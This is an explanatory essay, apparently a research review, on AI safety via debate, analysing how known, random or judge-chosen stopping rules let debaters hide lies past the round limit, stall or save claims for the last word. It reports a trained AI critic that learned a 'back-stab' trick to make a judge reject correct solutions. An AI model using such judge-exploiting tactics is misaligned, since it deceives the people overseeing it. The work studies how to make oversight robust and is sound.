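With T+1 levels available, Alice should make statements that she can defend at depth T and whose rivals Bob can't defend at that depth. This is a higher standard than just being defensible, but it only covers rival claims that would lead the judge to a different conclusion.

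In the shortened debate about eight numbers, Alice's 32 and Bob's 31 are equally defensible, so the judge should ignore both. But if the judge can tell odd numbers from even ones, Bob can argue without splitting the list. He can point out that 3 is the only odd number among 14, 3, 8 and 6, so their sum must be odd and can't be 32. Alice has no defence against this, and the judge can check it by looking at the four numbers.

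Bob's argument doesn't prove that the sum is 31, since 29 and 33 are also odd, but it is enough to rule out Alice's answer. It works only because her wrong answer happened to be even. If she had claimed 33 for the last four numbers, he would have needed another argument, and there might not have been one that fit.

Christiano thinks that if neither debater has an argument that fits in the remaining rounds, the judge should stay uncertain about the disputed step and carry that uncertainty over to the original question. A judge who is 60% confident in a step can't be more than 60% confident in a conclusion that requires it.

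### Arguing that a question is too deep to settle

Irving and colleagues want debaters to be able to win by admitting ignorance. Otherwise, questions too hard for the debate might produce misleading answers that nobody could distinguish from good ones. But debate would be useless if a debater could win any debate by saying "I don't know", so they require a debater who admits ignorance to argue successfully that the ignorance is justified.

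In the holiday example, Alice could argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to rank with confidence. To defeat her, Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets, not even one that the judge finds hard to compare with it.

Debaters can sometimes test a claim like Alice's by acting on it within the debate. Suppose the question is who would win a board game with perfect play, and the debate can last only 100 moves. Alice says the game will go on too long to resolve. They then play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay her loss. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the debate was long enough to resolve the question. If he doesn't, Irving and colleagues say, Alice has proved that the result depends on lines of play too long for the debate.

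This is a proof only if Bob plays as well as possible. If he misses a win in 80 moves, Alice's claim will go unrefuted even though it is false. The judge has to trust Bob's skill, as they do when they treat his silence as evidence.

Alice also can't justify her ignorance merely by showing that long games exist. Irving and colleagues note that professional games of Go very rarely last more than 400 moves, although researchers have constructed artificial games that last more than 10^47. Those long games don't affect who wins if a good player can always avoid them.

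Two small game trees illustrate the distinction. One player, Max, wants a high final score, and the other, Min, wants a low one. Max moves first, and the debate is about whether perfect play gives a score of 4 or less. Some lines of play last three moves, but the debaters can play only two.

In the first tree, Min can always steer the game to a score of 4 or 2 on the second move, which proves that the score is at most 4. Max can't prove ignorance, because Min never has to enter the three-move lines. In the second tree, the true value is 5, so the claim is false, but two moves aren't enough to show it. Max heads for a three-move line, and Min can avoid it only by accepting a score of 10, which is even worse for Min. The debate therefore stops with the score undecided, and Max has shown that two moves can't settle the question.

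If the judge accepts weak arguments for ignorance, debaters may learn to claim that nobody can know anything for certain. Irving and colleagues think the organisers would notice if debaters admitted ignorance so often that debate became useless. The organisers might not notice the opposite problem, in which Alice should admit ignorance but Bob can't win by pointing this out.

The AI debaters in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* are not allowed to concede, so if three rounds are too few to establish either statement, neither can tell the judge so.

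Li and colleagues let Bob make a different objection, that Alice's argument is too fragile. Suppose Alice says that a modelling assumption is sound because most published papers on the subject support it. If she counts two thirds of the papers as supporting it but fewer than half really do, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob checks one of the papers she counted as supporting it at random, he has at least a one in four chance of catching her.

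If Alice instead counts 50 papers out of 99, one misreported paper could overturn her conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the rules of Li and colleagues, he can win immediately by showing that her argument is this sensitive, so the judge doesn't have to interpret an unresolved dispute about the 50 papers. But Alice then loses even if her count is right, so an honest debater can defend a true answer only if there is an argument for it that is less sensitive to a single error.

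### When further rounds can't change the result

In the debates discussed so far, the judge could settle a dispute only once it reached a certain depth. In other debates, the judge weighs many separate pros and cons, each of which shifts their opinion a little. Kovařík and Carey show that the judge of such a debate can sometimes know the result before the last round.

They assume that the facts are independent pieces of evidence, in the sense that once the judge knows the right answer, learning one fact says nothing about the others. They measure the judge's belief in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that a claim is true. A 50% belief has log-odds of 0, and with natural logarithms, log-odds of 5 correspond to about 99.3%. Each fact then adds or subtracts a fixed amount, its strength:

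log-odds after = log-odds before + log[P(fact if true) / P(fact if false)]

In a debate of N rounds, each debater does best by revealing the N strongest facts on their own side. If they also reveal them in order, strongest first, the judge can limit what is still to come. After n rounds, N − n remain. If a debater's latest fact had strength s, none of their later facts can be stronger, so together they can add at most:

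(N − n) × s

Suppose Alice answers 90% and Bob answers 10%, so the midpoint is 50%, or log-odds of 0. The judge's belief is at log-odds of 5, two rounds remain, and Bob's latest fact had a strength of 2. He can lower the belief by at most 4, to log-odds of 1, still on Alice's side of the midpoint. The result is fixed, so the debate can stop. With three rounds left, he might have lowered it by 6, to −1, and won.

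Stopping early doesn't change who wins, but it may leave the judge with the wrong degree of confidence. In this example, two more rounds could have lowered the judge's belief from 99.3% to 73%.

Kovařík and Carey also limit the error that remains after the last round. Suppose the answer depends on at most K facts. The debaters have revealed 2N of them, so at most K − 2N are missing. Let s be the strength of the last fact from whichever debater finished with the stronger one. Even if all the missing facts favour the same side, the log-odds can be wrong by at most:

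s × (K − 2N)

If the answer depends on ten facts, four rounds reveal eight of them. If the last two facts revealed had strengths of 0.5 and 0.3, the two unrevealed facts can together shift the log-odds by at most 1. A judge who finishes at 88% then knows that the full evidence would support a belief between 73% and 95%.

To use this limit, the judge must know K, know how strong each fact is and update correctly. The debaters must tell the truth and reveal their strongest evidence first. In the model, they have no reason to choose that order, because the strengths add up to the same total in any order. If a debater can save a strong fact for the last round, neither limit holds, so the organisers would have to enforce the order.

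The limits can also fail badly when the facts aren't independent evidence. Kovařík and Carey consider whether an odd number of K facts are true, when each is equally likely to be true or false. The judge's belief stays at 50% until the last fact appears, because that fact could still change the answer. If neither debater alone has enough rounds to reveal all K facts, the best strategy for both is to answer 50%, which is always off by 50 percentage points.

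Every fact before the last has zero strength in this debate. A judge who applied the early-stopping rule would conclude further rounds could add nothing, even if the next fact would settle the question. The same problem arises when debaters split a list of numbers. Alice's partial sums give the judge no reason to change their mind about the total until the dispute reaches a pair the judge can add.

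## How debaters act when they know how many rounds remain

Debaters who know how long a debate will last can choose arguments that fit the number of rounds, as Christiano hopes, but they can also save a false claim until nobody can answer it. Demski asked in 2020 whether the debaters know the length, and Christiano said yes. Demski replied that he was confused about why anyone would tell them.

### Demski's objection

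Demski's argument starts from the end of the debate:

1. Both debaters know which statement will be the last.
2. Nobody can attack the last statement, so its author can safely say something indefensible.
3. Only one statement follows the one before it, so that one only has to survive an attack that takes a single step.
4. The statement before that only has to survive two steps, and so on back to the beginning.

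In a debate of ten statements, for example, a flaw that takes four steps to expose is safe in any of the last four.

Game theorists call this kind of reasoning backward induction, and in some games it rules out cooperation in every round. Suppose two selfish players repeat a prisoner's dilemma a known number of times. They betray each other in the last round because neither can retaliate afterward. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they betray each other there too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round.

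Demski's premises alone don't imply that the whole debate collapses, because nine more statements follow the first of ten. It collapses only if a false claim at the end can win the debate outright, since nothing said earlier would then matter. Demski proposed ending debates at random, but Christiano thought the judge could solve the problem.

### Christiano's reply

Under Christiano's rule, a judge with no depth left accepts only what is self-evident, and any doubt about a late claim also counts against whatever depends on it. If Alice's answer needs two unrelated facts that she asserts only in her last statement, a judge who gives each a 50% chance can give her answer at most a 25% chance.

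Christiano used the same reasoning to answer another of Demski's worries, that debaters might make circular arguments too long to trace in full before the debate ends. The debate has to stop at some claim in the circle, and the judge will be unsure of that claim and therefore of everything that rests on it.

Alice can still end with an indefensible statement under this rule, but she gains little from doing so. The reply therefore depends on the judge discounting late claims correctly.

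### Solving a three-statement debate

Suppose the question is whether a shop made a profit last year, and in fact it made a loss. The judge can't read the full accounts but can check any single page that a debater shows. Alice answers, Bob argues against her answer, and Alice has the last word.

If Alice truthfully says "loss", Bob can only invent an objection, for example that the accounts leave out a large order. Alice can then show the page that lists the order. If she says "profit", Bob can show the page with the annual loss. In both cases, Alice can use her last statement to make up something the judge can't check, such as a correction the owner has since made to the accounts.

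The table gives invented probabilities that Alice wins; Bob wins otherwise. The cautious judge gives no credit to a late claim that nobody can check. The trusting judge believes any claim that nobody has answered.

| Alice's answer | Bob's reply | Alice's last statement | Cautious judge | Trusting judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss (true) | Invented objection | Page that refutes it | 90% | 90% |
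| Loss (true) | Invented objection | New uncheckable claim | 40% | 95% |
| Profit (false) | Page showing the loss | Nothing new | 10% | 10% |
| Profit (false) | Page showing the loss | New uncheckable claim | 10% | 95% |
| Profit (false) | Invented objection | Page that refutes it | 90% | 90% |
| Profit (false) | Invented objection | New uncheckable claim | 40% | 95% |

With the cautious judge, if Bob invents an objection, Alice's best reply is to show the page that refutes it, which gives her a 90% chance of winning. If he shows the page with the loss, she has a 10% chance whatever she says. Bob can work this out in advance, so he will show that page if she gives the false answer. Alice can predict this, so she tells the truth, which gives her a 90% chance instead of 10%.

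With the trusting judge, Alice always ends with a new claim and wins 95% of the time. Neither Bob's reply nor Alice's answer makes a difference. If the judge even slightly preferred hearing about profits, Alice would do better to lie.

Honesty can be Alice's better strategy even if the judge isn't perfectly cautious. If the judge believes uncheckable last claims 50% of the time, Alice wins half her debates with the false answer and still wins 90% with the true one. If the judge believes them 80% of the time, the true answer raises her win rate by only ten percentage points, so training would reward honesty weakly.

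A judge can also be too cautious. If the judge ignored everything in the last statement, including the page that refutes Bob's objection, Alice's true answer would win only 40% of the time. Bob would effectively have the last word and could win by inventing objections. The judge should therefore discount only the late claims they can't check.

Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) applies backward induction to real debates between language models. For each question, the researchers generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, at a cost of about $500. A weaker model judged every possible debate, and its estimate of the chance that the solution was right served as the payoff J. With perfect play, the proposer's result would be:

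max over solutions, min over critiques, max over rebuttals of J(solution, critique, rebuttal)

The researchers assumed that players are imperfect and use the best of a few options drawn at random. A player who draws ten times from a pool of 50 finds the strongest option with probability 1 − (49/50)^10, or about 18%.

Choosing critiques and rebuttals this way, instead of taking one at random, made no clear difference to the accuracy of the winning solutions, though the method was too noisy to detect small effects. But on one set of mathematical proofs, just giving the proposer the last word made it win more often and made its solutions less accurate.

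### A new claim in the last statement

*Research update: RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* (Wells and Velja, 2026) describes an AI debater that learned to exploit speaking last. Wells and Velja trained a language model to play both sides of debates about competition mathematics. In the longer version, a proposer gave a solution, a critic assessed it, the proposer responded and the critic spoke last. The critic learned to say first that the solution appeared correct, which gave the proposer nothing to rebut, and then to declare it wrong in the last statement. Wells and Velja call this a "back-stab" strategy.

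The judge, a smaller model, increasingly rejected correct solutions after about 50 training steps. A stronger judge made the same mistake, but more slowly and less often. The last word was only part of the cause, because the critic was also rewarded for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong, even when it was correct. The results come from a single random seed, but the judge behaved much like the trusting judge in the shop example. Its verdicts got worse even though the proposer's solutions kept becoming more accurate during training.

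*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (May 2026), a post by a former competitive debater, proposes borrowing a rule from American policy debate. Each side may introduce new arguments only in its early speeches, and the judge ignores any that first appear in the rebuttals. The side that speaks first also gets the last speech. To compensate, the high-school format gives the other side an eight-minute speech and a five-minute rebuttal with only a short cross-examination between them. The first side then has five minutes to answer both.

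This rule would stop Alice from claiming at the last moment that the owner had corrected the shop's accounts. It would also, if applied strictly, stop her from showing the page that refutes Bob's objection. In a comment on the post, Ethan Elasky, who works on AI debate, suggests allowing a late argument if it directly answers something new. The judge then has to decide which late arguments qualify, and a weak judge may get that wrong.

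Elasky also points out that, in theory, debate can decide only problems in the complexity class MA if both sides have to set out their whole case at the start. These are problems whose answers a fast program can check from one written proof with the help of random numbers. Longer debates can in theory decide problems in PSPACE, which is believed to be a much larger class.

Irving and colleagues suggest another remedy, in which both debaters write at the same time in each round, having seen only the earlier rounds. Barnes and colleagues used this arrangement for both arguments and objections. Neither debater gets the last word, but each can still make a false claim in the final round, when the other can no longer answer it. If both do, a trusting judge would choose the more appealing false claim.

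Simultaneous play may also be harder to learn. Debaters who take turns can look for the best reply to what the other has just written. If they write at the same time, the best statement may depend on what the opponent is about to write, and a debater may have to choose unpredictably, as in rock-paper-scissors.

The organisers could instead hold two debates on the same question, so that each debater speaks last once, and ask the judge who did better overall, though this gives the judge twice as much to read. If the debater who speaks last always wins, each debater wins once and the judge learns nothing, but a smaller advantage should cancel out. Go players correct for turn order more simply by giving the second player 6.5 extra points. Irving and colleagues consider doing the same in debate, which would require a judge who can award points.

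They also suggest detecting the problem by asking for the judge's opinion after several different statements. If each new statement still reverses that opinion at the end, the debate isn't working.

### Delay and the chess horizon

A debater who is losing can try to use up the remaining rounds. In an early debate that Barnes and colleagues ran about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater stalled by asking what varying density meant, and added a different question to gain control of the discussion.

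A debater benefits from delay whenever an unresolved dispute is better for her than a resolved one. Suppose Alice would win 10% of the time if there were enough rounds to settle the dispute, and a judge who can't decide picks a winner at random. Alice can then raise her chance of winning to 50% by stalling until the rounds run out.

Chess programs that search to a fixed depth also push losses past that depth. The computer scientist and chess master Hans Berliner described this in 1973 and called it the horizon effect. Suppose a program searches four moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, and finds that the opponent will capture its trapped bishop on the fourth. If the program first sacrifices a pawn, the opponent spends a move taking it, which delays the bishop's capture to the sixth move, beyond the program's search.

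The program doesn't search that far ahead, so it counts the bishop as saved. If a pawn is worth one point and a bishop three, the program calculates that it has cut its loss from three points to one, when it will actually lose both pieces, for a total of four.

In a debate, the remaining depth is the horizon, and the judge's verdict corresponds to the chess program's count of the pieces. Suppose Bob needs three levels to expose Alice's false claim, and three remain. If Alice can use up one of them on the definition of a word, Bob will run out of depth. A judge who trusts every claim that survives will then accept the false one, which is the same mistake the chess program makes.

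A chess game continues past the program's search limit, so the threat to the bishop soon comes back within the search and the mistake hurts the program's position. A debate ends at its limit, so no later round remains in which Bob could refute Alice. Unlike the program, Alice may know exactly which refutation she is avoiding. But the judge can read the whole debate and penalize her for the delay, whereas a program that counts the pieces at the end of its search doesn't take into account how they got there.

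Chess programmers reduce the horizon effect by searching further whenever a capture is pending. A fixed-length debate can't add rounds for a pending dispute, but the judge can treat the dispute as unsettled, as Christiano recommends.

Delay can also be legitimate, as Alice's was in the board game that Irving and colleagues limit to 100 moves. Bob could stop her delaying there by playing well if he had a quick win, but good play can't stop her from pretending not to understand him.

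Barnes and colleagues use cross-examination to counter evasive answers. Bob asks a question to a copy of Alice from the moment she made the disputed statement. The copy answers in at most 200 characters, without knowing how the debate continued. The exchange happens outside the main debate, and the judge sees it only if Bob quotes it.

Suppose Alice says that when air escapes from the iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases, so water spills over. If "displacement" refers only to the ice, it does increase, but that doesn't mean water will spill. If it also includes the air, it doesn't increase. Alice could switch between the two meanings depending on which step Bob challenged. By asking her copy first, Bob can find out which step is wrong and avoid wasting a level on the other one.

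People can't copy themselves, so Barnes and colleagues proposed rewinding a human debate when a debater's answer seems to have changed. A losing debater could then stall by forcing repeated rewinds, and the researchers had to rely on good faith to prevent this. They also worried that cross-examination might give debaters new ways to force a draw.

Sometimes the wording of a claim keeps a debater from stalling. If Alice says a particular lemma contains the *first* mistake in a proof, she has accepted everything before it. If Bob then derives the lemma from earlier results, she can't use up the remaining rounds by rejecting them one by one.

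A known limit also encourages debaters to fill the available space. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* describes policy debaters reading at about 300 words per minute to fit in more arguments, and raises the question of whether AI debaters with a word limit would develop a similarly compressed language. Under Irving and colleagues' rule, exposing one flaw is enough to win, so packing in arguments would be less useful because the opponent wouldn't have to answer them all.

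### Placing a lie just out of reach

Alice can also arrange her argument so that the debate ends just before it reaches her mistake. Suppose the debate about eight numbers allows two splits, but the rules don't require her to divide the list in half. The true total is 64, and she claims 65.

She splits off the first number, 7, and claims that the other seven add up to 58. Bob challenges this, so she splits off the 12 and claims that the remaining six add up to 46. The correct sum is 45, but no splits remain, and the judge can add only two numbers. Splitting the list in half each time would have exposed her in two splits, whereas splitting off one number at a time takes six. She could plan to run out of splits because she knew when the debate would end.

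The organisers could require debaters to split a list of numbers into equal halves, but most arguments have no obvious midpoint. A more general remedy is to let both debaters build an argument. Bob can then split the list into two parts that total 33 and 31. If Alice challenges the 31, he splits that part into 17 and 14, and if she challenges the 14, the judge can add 8 and 6. Two splits are enough for Bob to defend his answer, although they weren't enough to refute Alice's.

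Barnes and colleagues had both sides present arguments partly for this reason. Dishonest debaters often broke a question down in a misleading way, and the debates seemed to go worse when the honest side could only attack that breakdown. But letting both sides argue helps only if the debate follows Bob's argument. In their tests, the dishonest debater could choose which of the challenged objections to pursue, so Alice could have kept the debate on her own argument.

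Alice would then avoid being caught, but Christiano's judge would still give her no credit for her total of 46, because Bob could defend 45 equally well at that depth.

Under the 2019 rules, the last dispute decided the whole debate, so a debater might lie early and rely on winning a later dispute. The newer rules that Christiano described still count the result of the dispute, but they also penalize untenable earlier claims.

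Suppose a win is worth one point, and a lie raises Alice's chance of winning from 40% to 60%, an average gain of 0.2 points. If the penalty for lying is half a point and she has a 50% chance of receiving it, she loses 0.25 points on average, so she shouldn't lie. If she hides the lie deeply enough to reduce that chance to 10%, she loses only 0.05 points on average, so she gains by lying. Penalties can therefore deter lies that the debate is likely to reach, but not lies that Alice has placed beyond the round limit.

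Irving and colleagues consider using different debaters at every step, so that no debater has a reason to defend an earlier debater's lie. The judge would then have to decide who won each exchange, which may be much harder than judging the whole debate.

### Holding back evidence

A debater can also save true evidence for the end. If Alice had saved her true point about the passport for the last statement of the holiday debate, the judge would never have heard Bob's answer to it.

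Elasky, in the comments on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, expects AI debaters to learn this unless the rules discourage it. He suggests letting debaters pay for another round, as in the later rules of Barnes and Christiano, so that Alice can answer if Bob says something badly wrong at the end. If both want another round, the organisers choose at random who pays. The debate's length is then no longer strictly fixed, but Bob might save something for the extra round too.

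Simultaneous statements don't solve this problem. Elasky notes that they may encourage both debaters to hold back arguments until the last round, so he would combine them with a rule against late arguments or with paid extra rounds.

Debaters can also commit to an answer before revealing any evidence. Irving and colleagues tested this in their pixel game, where the judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from a few pixels. The debaters planned each move by searching through ways the game could end. In one version, the liar had to name a false digit before the game began. In the other, the liar won if the judge chose any wrong digit, so the liar could adapt to the pixels already revealed.

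| Pixels revealed | Honest wins when the liar can adapt | Honest wins when the liar must commit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 74.4% | 88.9% |

After committing to a digit, the liar could still save a useful pixel for later, but the pixel had to support that digit.

### Gambling when behind

A Go player who is behind may start a large fight. This makes the final score worse on average but creates a chance of winning, and a player who expects to lose anyway doesn't care by how much. Irving and colleagues expect debaters to take similar risks if the judge only declares a winner. A losing debater might search for a subtle argument that could prove important, which would help the judge, or might try a risky lie.

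A debater who knows how many rounds remain can better judge when to gamble. One who is slightly behind with many rounds left has time to recover without gambling, but with one round left may have nothing to lose by it. For the same reason, ice hockey teams that are a goal down often replace their goalkeeper with an extra attacker in the last few minutes.

Irving and colleagues suggest discouraging bad gambles by giving Alice a score between −1 and 1 and Bob the opposite score. Suppose Alice will finish at −0.2 if she continues honestly, while a false claim gives her a 30% chance of finishing at 0.4 and a 70% chance of finishing at −0.8. If only winning matters, she should lie, because honesty gives her no chance of winning. If the score matters, she should stay honest, because lying averages −0.44, which is worse than −0.2.

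Kosoy proposed a similar system in reply to Demski. The judge states the probability that each answer is correct, p₁ for the first debater's and p₂ for the second's. The first debater receives p₁ − p₂, and the second receives p₂ − p₁. If the judge gives Alice's answer 70% and Bob's 20%, Alice receives 0.5 and Bob receives −0.5.

Kosoy's system also reduces what a debater can gain from a final claim. Suppose Alice's last statement raises the judge's belief in her answer from 45% to 55% and lowers the belief in Bob's from 55% to 45%. If the judge only declares a winner, her statement turns a loss into a win. Under Kosoy's system, it raises her score only from −0.1 to 0.1.

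But graded scores require more from the judge than choosing a winner, and Irving and colleagues say it is unclear how to ask people for them. They suggest that win-or-lose verdicts could have the same effect if judges' decisions are noisy enough, since a debater who is slightly behind would still win sometimes without gambling.

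## Random, hidden and open-ended stopping compared with a known length

A debater can save a false claim for the last round only if she knows which round is last. Demski therefore suggested ending debates at random, "according to a memoryless distribution", so that every statement faces the same expected amount of later scrutiny.

For example, the organisers could give the debate a 20% chance of ending after each round. After any round, four more follow on average, because 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 4. Alice can't wait for a safe moment, because a lie in round thirty is as risky as a lie in round one.

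The number of remaining rounds varies widely around the average. The chance of getting at least d more rounds is 0.8^d, so one time in five there are none, and 59% of the time there are fewer than four. The table shows how often the debate would last long enough to expose a flaw that takes d more rounds to find. The second column gives the length of a list of numbers whose false total would take d rounds to expose by halving the list each round.

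| Rounds needed | Length of list | Random stopping, four more expected | Known length, four left | Known length, none left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 80% | Always | Never |
| 2 | 8 | 64% | Always | Never |
| 4 | 32 | 41% | Always | Never |
| 5 | 64 | 33% | Never | Never |
| 9 | 1,024 | 13% | Never | Never |

Random stopping gives the debate some chance of reaching any flaw, but it needs a much higher average limit to reach a particular one reliably. A known limit of nine rounds is always enough to expose a false total for 1,024 numbers. With a random limit that also averages nine rounds, the debate gets that far only 39% of the time. Raising that to 90% would take an average limit of about 85 rounds, although a debate could end sooner if the debaters settled the dispute.

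### Christiano's reply

Christiano agreed that "if you do it this way the debate really doesn't seem to work". He didn't explain why, but his judging rule suggests a reason.

Under that rule, the judge trusts an unchallenged statement because its author could have defended it with one fewer level. Each challenge uses up exactly one level, so the reasoning always reaches depth 0, where the judge decides alone.

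Under random stopping, a challenge doesn't reduce the expected number of remaining rounds. If four more rounds were expected before the challenge, four more are still expected after it. To know whether Alice could defend a claim with four expected rounds, the judge has to know whether she could defend the supporting claims with four expected rounds, so the judge's reasoning never reaches depth 0.

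This reconstruction would also explain the phrase "as you point out". Demski had proposed random stopping as an improvement, but in the same comment he worried about circular arguments and endless chains of argument. Christiano expects the judge to doubt whatever claim the debate stops at. Random stopping prevents debaters from planning for that point, as they could if they knew the depth.

Random stopping also hurts honest debaters. Christiano expects them to choose arguments that fit the available depth, but even a one-round argument gets cut off 20% of the time. The training protocols in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) use fixed sequences of one, two or three statements. If the debate had a 20% chance of stopping after each statement, the third, a rebuttal, would happen only 64% of the time.

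The formal theory has the same gap. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' model, the verifier runs only once, after the last round, so a debate that stopped early would need another rule to produce a verdict.

### Is random stopping hopeless?

The reconstruction explains why the judge's reasoning fails, but it doesn't show that random stopping would reward lying, because the debaters can count rounds from the flaw instead of from the end of the debate.

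Suppose the judge tosses a coin whenever the debate stops with the dispute unsettled. If Alice's claim is false and takes d rounds to expose, she wins only if the debate stops early and the coin favours her. If it is true and takes d rounds to prove, she wins unless the debate stops early and the coin goes against her:

- chance of winning with a false claim = 0.5 × (1 − 0.8^d)
- chance of winning with a true claim = 0.5 × (1 + 0.8^d)

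The difference between Alice's chance of winning with a true claim and with a false one is 0.8^d, the chance that the debate lasts long enough to reach a depth of d rounds. At a depth of two rounds, she wins 82% of the time with a true claim and 18% with a false one. At nine rounds, the figures are 57% and 43%.

If a debater knew that four rounds remained, she would win 100% of the time by being honest and 0% by being dishonest on a question of depth two, but 50% either way on a question of depth nine. Training with that limit would give her no reason to be honest about the deeper question. Random stopping would give her a weak reason, since honesty would raise her chance of winning by 13 percentage points. Whether that is enough depends on how many games the organisers can run, because each verdict is close to a coin toss.

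So Christiano's objection seems to matter more for a judge who needs the right answer in one debate than for a training process that averages over thousands of debates. Random stopping still does worse than a short fixed debate on shallow cases, because 18% of the lies that the fixed debate would always expose now win.

### Lies and silences when the end is random

Whether random stopping helps a liar depends on how the judge treats late claims. The earlier illustration assumed that a false statement escapes exposure with probability (1/2)^N when N more levels follow. On that assumption, one lie in sixteen escapes when four levels are known to remain, but one in three escapes when stopping is random and four more levels are expected on average, because many debates stop almost at once.

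But a liar who knows the length would wait until no levels remained, when every lie survives, rather than lie with four left. Under random stopping, her lie has at most a one in three chance of surviving, whenever she tells it.

Random stopping is better for a trusting judge, but a known length is better for a judge who gives no credit to late claims that nobody can check, because last-minute lies then gain nothing and most earlier lies fail.

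Under random stopping, the judge also has to look at what happened after each statement. If the debate stops just after Alice makes a claim, that claim gets no scrutiny, even though she expected four rounds of it. The judge should treat that claim like the last statement of a debate of known length.

If Bob had a chance to reply, his silence can be quite informative. Suppose a win is worth one point and he loses 0.1 points for opening another round, as in a version of the later rules by Barnes and Christiano. If he ignores a false claim, he has a 50% chance of winning. Challenging a flaw d rounds deep raises that chance by 0.5 × 0.8^d, which outweighs the 0.1-point loss for any flaw up to seven rounds deep.

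Bob's silence then suggests that he sees no flaw within seven rounds, and it suggests this as strongly in round thirty as in round one. With a known length, the judge can infer less from silence each round. Without one, however, the judge has to reconstruct Bob's calculation, including what Bob expects the judge to do, whereas a known length would give the number of rounds directly.

### What carries over from repeated games

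Random endings are known to be able to sustain cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players get 3 points each per round if both cooperate and 1 each if both betray, while a player who betrays a cooperating partner gets 5. Each player plans to cooperate until the other betrays, and then betray for the rest of the game.

If each round has an 80% chance of leading to another, a player who keeps cooperating expects 15 points, from 3 points per round over an average of five rounds. A player who betrays at once gets 5 points and then an average of 4 more, for a total of 9. Cooperation scores higher because another round, with a chance to retaliate, is always likely. With exactly five rounds, selfish players would betray each other from the start.

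Random stopping removes the safe last move in debate, as it does in repeated cooperation games, but debaters have no joint gain to protect because one side's win is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues similarly argue that repeating a zero-sum game doesn't change optimal play, even if debaters remember earlier debates, because each debater can do as well by treating every debate separately. We can therefore infer little about whether random stopping would make AI debaters more honest from evidence that people cooperate more when a game ends at random.

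Cooperation between debaters would be a problem. If the fee for a challenge goes to no one, the game is no longer exactly zero-sum, because both debaters save points by leaving each other's claims alone. A random ending could help them keep cooperating in this way, for the same reason that it helps players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Giving the fee to the opponent would remove the shared saving.

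### Hidden limits

Keeping a fixed limit secret doesn't have the same effect as random stopping. Suppose the debaters know that the organisers picked a limit from one to ten rounds, with each equally likely. In round one, they expect 4.5 more rounds. By round six they expect two, by round nine half a round, and in round ten they know it is the last. They can therefore still save false claims for later rounds. Only a constant chance of stopping after each round keeps the expected number of remaining rounds the same.

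If the judge knows the limit but the debaters don't, the judge can easily read too much into Bob's silence, because that silence depends on how many rounds Bob thought he had. Knowing the limit mainly helps the judge recognize when Bob was silent because he had no chance to speak.

The opposite arrangement, in which only the debaters know the limit, is worse. Alice can time her lies to suit the limit, and when the debate ends, the judge can't tell whether the debaters had nothing left to dispute or had run out of rounds.

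Suppose half of all unchallenged statements are made with three levels left and half with none. On the earlier assumption, silence multiplies the odds that a statement is true by eight in the first case and leaves them unchanged in the second. If the judge can't tell the cases apart, a false statement goes unchallenged 56% of the time, so silence multiplies the odds by only 1.8. If Alice makes all her false statements at the end, the judge learns nothing from silence. OpenAI's 2019 rules avoid this problem because the judge knows whether any depth remains.

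### Stopping when a debater resigns

If a debate ends only when one side resigns, as in the holiday example of Irving and colleagues, a debater who stops can't have run out of time. But stopping shows only that the debater doesn't expect another statement to change the judge's mind, and an honest debater facing a stubborn judge might resign for the same reason.

A losing debater also has little reason to resign when there is no penalty for continuing. If each extra statement has a 5% chance of permanently confusing the judge, a liar who makes fourteen of them has a better than even chance of winning.

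Organisers could penalise debaters for each extra round. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* rejects this for its own debates, where debaters can't resign, because a debater who expected to lose might argue badly to lose faster. If debaters could resign, they would no longer have that reason to argue badly, but the penalty would still discourage an honest debater who is behind from continuing.

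### Stopping when the judge has heard enough

A computer can end a debate after N rounds, but Kovařík and Carey note that it takes a judge to recognise when the debaters no longer have anything relevant to say. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* leaves the decision to the judge and charges for delay. If p is the probability that the judge gives to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge has continued the debate, the judge's score is:

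log₂(p) − 0.05t

Suppose a judge is 89% confident and is right 89% of the time at that confidence. A judge who stops now loses an average of 0.5 points to the remaining uncertainty. If another round carries a 0.05-point penalty and will either settle the question or reveal nothing, it is worth holding only if it has at least a 10% chance of settling the question. Above about 99.4% confidence, the judge should stop even if the next round would certainly settle the question, because the average loss from stopping is smaller than the penalty.

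To use this rule well, the judge has to estimate the value of arguments nobody has made yet, such as the passport argument in the holiday debate.

Kovařík and Carey describe a kind of question on which a judge's confidence doesn't indicate whether the verdict is right. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of ten documents are forged. The judge initially gives each document a 1% chance of being forged, but in fact all ten are. Before seeing any of them, the judge is 91% sure that the number is even. The first forgery makes the judge 92% sure that it is odd, and the second makes the judge about as sure that it is even. The judge stays over 90% confident but changes sides each time a forgery is revealed, so the verdict depends on when the debate stops.

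When the debaters don't know when the judge will stop, a lying Alice does best to make her most striking false claim at the start, hoping that the judge will stop before Bob can answer. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the debaters write their opening statements without seeing each other's, and the judge may stop straight after them. The debaters can also see the judge's current probabilities, which may help them guess when the end is near. But Bob has less reason to hold back evidence than in a debate of known length, since he might never get to use it.

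Some judges ended those debates too soon. The researchers suggest requiring at least one more round after the first, and after any change in the judge's preferred answer. This would guarantee a chance to reply when an unanswered claim is most likely to decide the debate.

### Stopping when belief settles

A debate can also stop when new arguments no longer change the judge's mind. Evan Hubinger proposed a version of this in *AI safety via market making* (2020), a variant of debate in which the two models have different roles. One predicts what a human will eventually believe about a question. The other, the adversary, writes an argument meant to move the human as far as possible from that prediction. The first model then makes a new prediction that takes the argument into account.

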